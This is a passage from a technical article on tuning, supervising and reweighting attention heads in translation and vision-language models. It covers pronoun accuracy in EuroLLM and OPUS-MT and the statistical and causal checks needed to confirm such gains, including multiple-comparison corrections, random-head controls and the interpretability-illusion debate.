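The largest gain was almost 5 points, in the model without context. All twelve combinations improved, even though the training examples came from talks and the test examples came from film and television subtitles. General translation quality hardly changed, with the BLEU score on the IWSLT test set moving by at most 0.15 for any tuned head.

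The gains from training shrink as the context grows. With no context, training head d-6-4 achieved 87 per cent of the gain from forcing its attention, but this fell to 72 per cent with one preceding sentence and 41 per cent with three. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the head gets little practice at finding distant nouns, because only about a fifth of the training examples have an antecedent two or more sentences back, or that the vectors reaching the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent. A longer context also gives the trained head more nouns to choose from, whereas forcing attention puts it directly on the right one.

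Head c-5-1 only has to find the English pronoun in the current sentence, and it kept at least 83 per cent of its forced gain with every context size. Longer inputs therefore don't weaken head tuning in general. The shortfall is concentrated in the heads that have to find an antecedent, which fits all three explanations. Training on more examples with distant antecedents would test the first explanation.

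Maka and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with EuroLLM 1.7B and one preceding sentence, using 13,640 annotated examples. Training took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card. The unmodified model got 83.14 per cent of the German pronouns right.

| Head | The German pronoun attends to | Forced gain | Tuned gain | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | – | 21.41 | 0.7862 |
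| 19-4 | German antecedent, as input | 2.84 | 2.72 | 21.33 | 0.7857 |
| 18-6 | German antecedent, as input | 3.00 | 2.25 | 21.19 | 0.7862 |
| 18-6 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | 2.64 | 1.95 | 20.90 | 0.7858 |
| 21-15 | English pronoun, as input | 3.58 | 1.00 | 21.39 | 0.7861 |

Head 19-4 kept almost all of its forced gain, and head 18-6 kept about three quarters on either relation. Head 21-15 had the largest forced gain of the four but kept just over a quarter of it. BLEU fell by half a point in one case and by much less in the others, while COMET barely changed. Some side effects are unsurprising because the new query and key matrices apply at every position in every text, whereas forcing changes a head's attention at only one position.

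Maka and colleagues do not explain the result for head 21-15. The head only has to attend to the English pronoun, so difficulty in finding a distant noun can't be the reason. Head c-5-1 learned a similar relation with little loss, but it already attended strongly to the English pronoun before tuning. Head 21-15 had more to learn if it started with much less attention to that pronoun.

The loss may also have been weaker. The 2026 study describes it as the squared error between attention scores. If these are the scores after the softmax, a neglected token receives the weak signal described above. Alternatively, the head may have learned to attend to the pronoun, but its new attention at other positions cancelled part of the benefit. Measuring the tuned head's attention to the pronoun on the test examples would narrow this down. If that attention is still low, the training failed to redirect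 the head, whereas if it is high, the loss of accuracy arises elsewhere.

The results show that a model can learn part of the gain that comes from forcing its attention. Neither study reports what ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples would have achieved, so it is unclear whether supervising attention is the best way to use several thousand annotated pronouns.

### Supervising attention with marked evidence

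Before head tuning existed, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues added a term to the training objective of translation models to encourage attention to concentrate on context phrases that human translators had marked as important (*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, 2021). Mąka and colleagues describe this method as similar to head tuning, but head tuning selects one head by its measured effect and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

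Marking phrases by hand takes a lot of work. Two methods from 2026 obtain their attention targets in other ways, and both have been compared with training without attention supervision.

### Training on one question at a time

Test-time training updates a model's weights for a single input before it answers. *EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help small language models answer questions about long documents. For each question, the method finds likely evidence in the document, trains the model to attend to it, and then has the model answer with the whole document still in its prompt.

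To find the evidence, the method first divides the document at points where the text becomes unusually hard for the model to predict. It then scores each chunk $s$ by how much it helps the model predict the question $q$:

$$r(s) = \text{loss}(q) - \text{loss}(q \text{ after } s).$$

A chunk about bats makes a question about bats easier to predict, so it gets a high score. The method keeps the four highest-scoring chunks and builds a target attention distribution over the document's tokens. It divides 60 per cent of the attention equally among the tokens in these chunks and 40 per cent equally among the rest. In a document of 10,000 tokens with 2,000 in the selected chunks, each selected token has a target of 0.0003, six times the 0.00005 for every other token. This target is much milder than forcing 99 per cent of a head's attention onto one noun, which makes sense when the selection may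 be wrong.

The training loss compares this target with the attention from the question's last token in one middle layer, averaged over all the layer's heads. Training then updates small adapters on the query matrices fifteen times. The document's keys and values stay fixed, so the model does not have to process the document again after each update.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with qTTT, an earlier form of test-time training that also changes only the queries. qTTT trains the model to predict the next token in sampled stretches of the document, without regard to the question. The scores are averages over six sets of questions.

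| Model | Full document, no training | qTTT | EASE-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.5 | 22.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

qTTT also produces most of the improvement over the untrained model, so only the remaining 0.5 to 1.9 points can come from directing attention toward selected evidence. The smallest of these gains, for Llama 3.2 1B, depends on a single test. The model scored 4.8 points higher on MultiFieldQA than it did with qTTT, but slightly lower on average across the other five tests.

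A better-controlled comparison used the same selected chunks for both kinds of training. Qwen3-1.7B scored higher when its attention was trained than when it was trained on next-token prediction: 36.6 against 30.5 on HotpotQA, 39.2 against 37.0 on QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and 44.6 against 43.7 on MultiFieldQA. On HotpotQA, next-token training on the evidence scored about the same as no training (30.4). Repeating the right passages in training evidently did not teach the model to use them, but an explicit attention target did.

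The method needs no human annotation, but it repeats the training for every question. On three of the tests, it took an average of 9.1 seconds per question, compared with 6.7 for qTTT. Yuan and colleagues tested only small models and caution that larger ones, which may already use long documents better, could respond differently.

### Teaching reasoning models where to look

In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) applied attention supervision to Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model answers questions about small details in large photographs. A 4K image becomes about 8,100 tokens, and the relevant object may occupy only a few.

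The researchers first checked that the vectors contained the evidence. On 524 questions, the model was right 60.1 per cent of the time with all the image tokens and 60.7 per cent with only the tokens from the relevant region, taken after the encoder had processed the whole image. Accuracy fell to 38.0 per cent with tokens from an equal area elsewhere in the image. The model had the information but had to select it from thousands of other tokens.

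A few heads do much of this selecting. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of questions to rank 128 heads by their attention to marked regions. Removing the top four lowered accuracy to 60.3 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent after removing four random heads from the same layers. The top heads also became less selective for the right region as the reasoning grew longer. Raising their attention to the whole image did not meaningfully improve accuracy, which was 74.1 per cent before and at most 74.2 per cent after.

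Their method, Localization-Head Alignment, therefore teaches ten such heads where in the image to attend. When the model's reasoning states a fact such as "the kite is blue", the method looks at the position where the model predicts "kite". It compares a head's attention to the kite's tokens, $p(G)$, with its attention to an equal number of background tokens, $p(B)$:

$$L = -\log \frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}.$$

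If the kite receives 3 per cent of the attention and the background tokens 1 per cent, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If the kite's share doubles while the background's stays the same, the fraction rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15.

This loss depends only on the ratio, so it avoids the weak signal for neglected tokens. Differentiating it gives a combined signal of $p(B)/(p(G)+p(B))$ on the kite's pre-softmax scores, so a head that gives the kite and the background 0.1 per cent each receives the same signal as one that gives them 30 per cent each. The loss also does not depend on the head's total attention to the image, so training does not push the head to neglect the text.

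The method uses the attention loss in two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce its own correct answers while the attention loss trains the selected heads. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, and the attention loss applies to the reasoning that led to them. The reward does not depend on attention. Annotated boxes around objects supply the regions during training, but the trained model works without them.

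| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 4,678 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 3,730 |
| Fine-tuning with attention loss | 76.1% | 3,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 3,876 |
| Fine-tuning with attention loss, then reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 3,112 |
| Attention loss in both stages | 76.6% | 3,541 |

The most reliable comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, which differ only in whether the first stage included the attention loss. The difference was 1.8 points before rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.9. The model with attention training also wrote about 20 per cent fewer tokens. The training set contained only 65 answers, and the attention loss acted on just 44 of their tokens.

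Evidence for the second use of the loss is weaker. Keeping the attention loss during reinforcement learning added 0.9 points over an otherwise identical run without it, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.2. Wang and colleagues also trained each reinforcement-learning configuration only once, so these intervals do not include variation between training runs.

The attention changed more clearly. Over 50 steps of reinforcement learning with the attention loss, the heads' average preference for the right region, measured by the fraction in the loss, rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Without the attention loss, it stayed at 0.76. Rewards for correct answers changed which reasoning the model tended to produce but hardly affected where these heads attended. At the start of this stage, the gradient from the rewards was more than ten times as large as the one from the attention loss, but it had no consistent effect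 on the heads' preference for the right region.

Choosing which heads to train may also matter. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) trains the average attention of a whole layer toward the marked region during reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 73.6 per cent, three percentage points below their own method. But the two training procedures differ in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting heads.

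An adapted version of the method trained attention at the answer position in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model that answers without written reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, this model scored 2.5 points higher on two of the tests than one given ordinary fine-tuning (interval 0.3 to 4.7).

### Changing how much a head's output counts

All these methods change where heads attend. If a head already gathers the right information but other components outweigh it, a more direct remedy is to multiply its output by a number. With a weight $w_h$ for each head, the heads in a layer together add

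$$\sum_h w_h\, o_h$$

to the residual stream. An ordinary model has $w_h = 1$ for every head. Setting a weight to 0 removes the head, so the ablations described earlier are an extreme form of reweighting. A weight above 1 strengthens the head, one between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative weight reverses its effect. The attention scores of the reweighted heads do not change, although heads in later layers may respond to the new outputs.

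Suppose two heads determine whether a model writes "sie" or "er". A positive output from either head favours "sie", and a negative output favours "er". Head E identifies the antecedent's gender correctly but has only a weak effect on the choice. Head F follows the gender of the nearest noun, which is often the wrong one, and has a strong effect.

| Right pronoun | Head E | Head F | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 2 and 0.5 |
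|---|---|---|---|---|
| sie | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| sie | +0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| er | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| er | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

With equal weights, the model gets two of the four pronouns right, although head E alone would get all four. Doubling head E's weight and halving head F's corrects both errors, and raises the probability of "sie" in the second sentence from 23 to 65 per cent. Training can find such weights by raising the probability of the right answer with the rest of the model frozen. This training needs sentences with known answers, but nobody has to mark the antecedents.

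Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, found real components that resemble head E. They separated a language model's output into the contributions of its heads and feed-forward networks and tested each contribution as a classifier. Some components did well on tasks where the whole model did poorly, while others did much worse than chance or always gave the same label. Chang and colleagues then learned a weight for each component from a few labelled examples. With 24 examples, Llama 2 7B was on average 6 points more accurate over eight tasks than when the prompt contained 24 examples. We can infer little from this about how reweighting compares with fine-tuning. *Attention Head Reweighting*, from July 2026, is a more recent method that changes how much each head's output counts but not what the head attends to.

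### Which remedy suits which fault

Reweighting can't replace head tuning for a head that ignores the cue, because it amplifies everything the head writes. Take the earlier head C, which gives the antecedent 3 per cent of its attention. Suppose the antecedent's value pushes by +4 for a feminine noun and −4 for a masculine one, while the head's other tokens push by −0.2 on average. The head's output is

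$$0.03 \times 4 - 0.97 \times 0.2 = -0.074$$

for the feminine noun and −0.314 for the masculine one. Both push towards "er". Multiplying the output by ten gives −0.74 and −3.14, which still favours "er" in both cases, and a negative weight would favour "sie" in both. Raising the head's attention to 0.99 gives about +3.96 and −3.96, so the head separates the two genders.

By contrast, if head E already puts 95 per cent of its attention on the antecedent, head tuning can increase its contribution to the output by only a few per cent, while reweighting can double it.

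| What is wrong | Suitable remedy | What the training examples must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The head gives the cue little attention, but the cue's value would help | Head tuning or another form of attention supervision | The position of the cue |
| The head attends to the cue and writes useful information, but other components outweigh it | Reweighting | The right answer |
| The head attends to the cue but writes almost nothing useful from it | Training the value and output matrices, or ordinary fine-tuning | The right answer |

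Because of the third case, reweighting is not always the right fix when a head attends to information that the model does not use. If the head's push is tiny, like that of head B earlier, a weight large enough to make it matter would also amplify whatever else the head writes.

An engineer can often choose between head tuning and reweighting before training anything. If accuracy rises when the head is forced to attend to the cue, head tuning is worth trying. If accuracy rises when the engineer doubles the head's output without changing its attention, reweighting is a better candidate. For some heads, both tests may raise accuracy. With OPUS-MT's head d-6-4, a larger weight might help in examples where the head already attends strongly to the antecedent, and tuning might help where it attends weakly.

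## Checking that a gain from redirected attention is real

A rise in accuracy after someone forces, steers or tunes a head does not prove that the model now uses the cue better. The rise may be due to chance, changing another head or directing attention to another token might have raised accuracy as much, or the gain may disappear when the model generates translations freely. Chance is the easiest to check because the test needs only the answers the model has already given.

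### Luck among thousands of tests

When Maka and colleagues tested all 3,840 head-relation pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B, the threshold for a helpful pair was the top of the unmodified model's 99 per cent confidence interval, a gain of 0.8 points. A result that varies only by chance falls outside such an interval 1 per cent of the time, and above it half as often. The expected number of useless pairs that would pass is therefore

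$$3840 \times 0.005 \approx 19.$$

For the 13,440 pairs of EuroLLM 9B, it would be 67. Pairs that pass by chance tend to have gains just above the threshold, are scattered across layers and relations, and lose their gains on new examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 case of this error, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised language model, which had learned nothing. Some of the model's internal measurements correlated with the sentiment of the sentences at the 5 per cent level.

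The paper names two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent over 3,840 pairs, each pair must be tested at the 0.00026 per cent level, which raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 1.5 points. This will miss some real but modest gains. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false results among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $kq/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the share of false results the researcher will tolerate. The first $k$ pairs count as helpful.

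But the figure of 19 is only a rough guide, because the confidence interval describes how the unmodified model's accuracy would vary between different samples of examples. The forced and unmodified models answer the same 12,000 examples, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Only the answers that change are relevant to the comparison. If forcing corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$, McNemar's test for paired results uses

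$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Suppose two heads each add 60 right answers, or 0.5 points. The first corrects 80 answers and spoils 20, which gives $z = 6$, so its gain is almost certainly not chance. The second corrects 530 and spoils 470, which gives $z = 1.9$, so its gain may well be chance. Someone relying on the interval of 0.8 points would dismiss both gains, because each is smaller than 0.8 points.

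The paired test also suggests that fewer than 19 of Maka and colleagues' helpful pairs are flukes. A gain of 0.8 points is 96 answers, which passes the paired test at the 99 per cent level unless forcing changes more than about 1,400 outcomes. Their gradient ranking supports this too. With one sentence of context, every helpful pair was in the top 1 per cent, or about 38 pairs. If 19 flukes were scattered at random over the ranking, the chance of even one landing in the top 1 per cent would be only 17 per cent. The ranking is not fully independent evidence, since it was produced from the same examples as the gains.

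A fresh test set removes that dependence and corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many noisy results. If forcing a useless pair changes 400 answers, each as likely to improve as to worsen, the standard error of its gain is $\sqrt{400}/12000$, or 0.17 points. The largest apparent gain among 3,840 such pairs would then be about 0.6 points. A researcher can avoid this exaggeration by choosing heads on half of the examples and measuring their gains on the other half, preferably keeping each film's subtitles within a single half.

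### Random tokens and random heads

An effect can be far larger than chance and still have nothing to do with the antecedent. For example, forcing a head to attend to the antecedent may help only because it stops the head from pushing the model towards "es". Forcing the same head to attend to a random noun at a similar distance would reveal this.

A control noun of a different gender is more informative. In the example of the bat and the window, forcing the head to attend to "Fenster" should raise the probability of "es" if the head passes on the noun's gender. If redirecting the head only stops it from doing harm, the choice of noun should make little difference. This control takes little compute because it only has to cover the few pairs that passed the earlier test.

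Neither Maastricht study reports a control of this kind, but one test by Mąka and colleagues partly serves as one. They spread each head's attention evenly, which would break up a harmful focus on any one token. The results matched those for $C = 0.01$, a setting that hardly changes a head that ignores the antecedent, so breaking up the old focus was apparently not enough to produce the gains. However, the researchers disregarded increases in accuracy at that setting, so they may have left out some gains from breaking up the focus.

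Comparing the chosen heads with random ones shows whether the choice of head matters. For forced attention, testing every pair already provides this comparison. Head tuning does not include one, and training can make almost any head look important.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this with an earlier method for making a language model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of Alpaca-7B and picks the 16 whose outputs best separate true from false answers. It then shifts each chosen head's output along a vector pointing from false answers towards true ones. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads did much better than the random sets ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

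That comparison was biased against the random heads, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head on which the probe does badly is also likely to get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads, allowing it to write to the residual stream only through those heads. On a score combining truthfulness and informativeness, the chosen heads did about as well as a version trained through all heads, but so did many of the random sets. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as training through all heads, and the probe had not done well on any of the five.

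The edited models were more truthful, so the gain was real, but it doesn't follow that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. Head tuning is probably less open to this mistake, because it changes where a head attends but not what the head writes from each token it attends to. If a random head's values contain no information about gender, new queries and keys will not add any. Measuring how much the choice of heads matters would still require tuning some random heads on the same examples.

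A third control applies the same change to every head. If slightly increasing attention to the antecedent in every head works as well as a larger increase in a selected head, there was no need to search for that head. This comparison also depends on how good the intervention is. With the original vectors, editing all of Alpaca's heads seemed no better than editing 16, but training through all of them did far better than either.

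*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) criticised the practice of confirming a component's role by editing it. A successful edit does not show whether edits work better at locations with stronger evidence, whether the behaviour can be changed only at the edited location, or whether another location would be better. The results from the tuned heads are mixed on the first point. In OPUS-MT, the head with the largest forced gain also had the largest tuned gain, but among the four pairs tuned in EuroLLM, the one with the largest forced gain had the smallest tuned gain.

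### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can put a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. A connection that is normally inactive may then affect the answer, and a researcher may mistake it for the model's usual mechanism.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and computes its output $y$ from them:

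$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third number carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher uses activation patching to copy part of the hidden state from a run in which the input was 5. The researcher copies only the component along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two numbers. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Copying the third number alone would have given the same output, so the patch appears to have found where the network stores its input. In fact, it changed the output by using the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

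They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used optimisation to search for a direction that carries the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the patch copies | Direction in feed-forward layer 8 | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
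|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer did not reproduce the effect at all. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random ones.

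The same mechanism may explain why people can edit a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that a common type of weight edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. Such an edit can create a new route to the desired answer instead of changing a stored fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". A network's states usually vary across inputs in directions that don't affect the output, so useful directions will often have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to $h_3$, the number that actually carries the signal in the tiny network. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classes even the genuine direction as an illusion.

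That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as ordinary patching requires, the output returns to 5. Rescaling has the same effect for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network has only one output and so only one direction that affects it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this tiny network. This does not explain the GPT-2 results, where the two locations behaved very differently.

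Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the name the model chose in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference, because several components usually contribute to one answer. Three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

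This dispute matters less for claims about underutilised heads than for claims about how a model normally works. Both sides agree that the patch can change the answer, but they disagree about what this reveals about normal operation. If someone claims that a model chooses "sie" because a certain head reads the noun's gender, a dormant pathway is a serious alternative explanation for the patch's effect. But calling a head underutilised means claiming that the model could use it in a way it normally doesn't, and a dormant pathway that corrects pronouns supports that claim.

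Forcing attention is also more constrained than patching along an arbitrary direction, because the head's output remains a weighted average of the value vectors in the text, as in normal operation. But if a head normally gives the antecedent 3 per cent of its attention, forcing that to 99 per cent may produce an output unlike any that later layers have received from it. A gain at $C = 0.25$ is therefore better evidence than one that appears only at $C = 0.99$. A gain after tuning is better still, because the head's own queries and keys produce the new attention.

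### From test scores to translations

Contrastive evaluation can overstate a gain because it only compares finished sentences. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of the version with "Sie" from 0.001 to 0.003, while the one with "Er" stays at 0.002. The model now passes, but it may still write a different sentence with the wrong pronoun. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that the heads picked by the probe did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice questions, but had no advantage in the text the model generated.

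One way to check a gain is to have the model translate and count the pronouns it gets right, as the original ctxPro test does. Maka and colleagues tuned heads on ctxPro's German pronoun examples, so checking those heads would require other examples. They also do not report whether any of the tuning examples overlap with ContraPro.

The model should then translate whole scenes in order, with its own earlier output as context. Maka and colleagues supplied the reference translation of the preceding sentence even when they measured BLEU and COMET. A pronoun can agree with a noun that the model has mistranslated, as with "Schläger", so a good test would record separately whether the noun is right and whether the pronoun agrees with it.

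Redirecting a head may also damage its other functions. BLEU over thousands of ordinary sentences can miss a large drop in performance on a rare construction, just as it misses most pronoun errors. For a multilingual model, the researcher should at least test other languages and other kinds of ambiguity. Other heads may change too. Maka and colleagues describe training the query and key projections of the selected layer, with the training loss applied to one head. In models where several heads share a set of keys, this would alter the attention of all those heads.

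### Whether something simpler works as well

A real gain may still not justify the effort. Maka and colleagues' figures show that supplying more context also helps, and this needs no training. The unmodified EuroLLM 1.7B gets 83.14 per cent of German pronouns right with one preceding sentence and 84.8 per cent with five. That is a gain of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.72 points for the best tuned head. The two gains might add up, but nobody has reported tuning with the longer context.

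Choosing another model can make a larger difference. The unmodified EuroLLM 9B reaches 87.8 per cent with five sentences, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is about the size of the smaller EuroLLM, reaches 69.9. Changing the prompt is also worth testing, because an instruction not to fact-check helped Nguyen and Salim's models far more consistently than reducing their attention to the false claim did.

The most important comparison for head tuning is ordinary fine-tuning on the same annotated examples, which does not require a search for the right head. That search can take longer than the training. With five sentences of context, forcing the 120 top-ranked pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B takes 24 hours on an H100, while tuning one head with one sentence of context took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card. A fair comparison would give both methods the same examples and computing time, and measure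 both pronoun accuracy and general quality.

### The checks applied to one tuned head

The best tuned head in EuroLLM 1.7B was head 19-4, which was trained to attend from the German pronoun to its antecedent. Its gain of 2.72 points equals about 326 more correct answers out of 12,000.

Maka and colleagues do not report how many answers the tuning corrected and spoiled, but the totals are enough to rule out chance. The unmodified model made 2,023 errors, so tuning cannot have corrected more than that. For a net gain of 326, it cannot have spoiled more than 1,697. In this worst case,

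$$z = \frac{326}{\sqrt{2023 + 1697}} \approx 5.3,$$

which still exceeds the value of 4.7 that Bonferroni's correction requires for 3,840 pairs. This covers luck in the sample of examples, but not variation between training runs, for which the researchers report no figures.

| Check | Evidence for head 19-4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | z is at least 5.3 | Passed |
| Fresh test set | Tuning used ctxPro, but ContraPro served both to select the head and to measure the gain | Partly passed |
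| Random tokens | None reported | Not run |
| Random heads | The forced test covered all heads, but the researchers tuned only pairs with large forced gains | Partly passed |
| Same change in all heads | None reported | Not run |
| Reachable state | The head's own queries and keys produce almost all of the forced gain | Passed |
| Pronouns in generated text | None reported | Not run |
| The model's own translations as context | None reported | Not run |
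| General translation quality | BLEU and COMET barely changed | Passed for German |
| Other languages and tasks after tuning | None reported | Not run |
| Better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning | None reported | Not run |

There is good evidence that this training improves EuroLLM's ranking of German pronouns, but much weaker evidence that head 19-4 was the right head to train or that users would get better translations. Tuning a few random heads from layer 19 on the same 13,640 examples would test the choice of head, and should take less than an hour per head. Scoring the pronouns in the tuned model's free translations would help test whether users get better translations.
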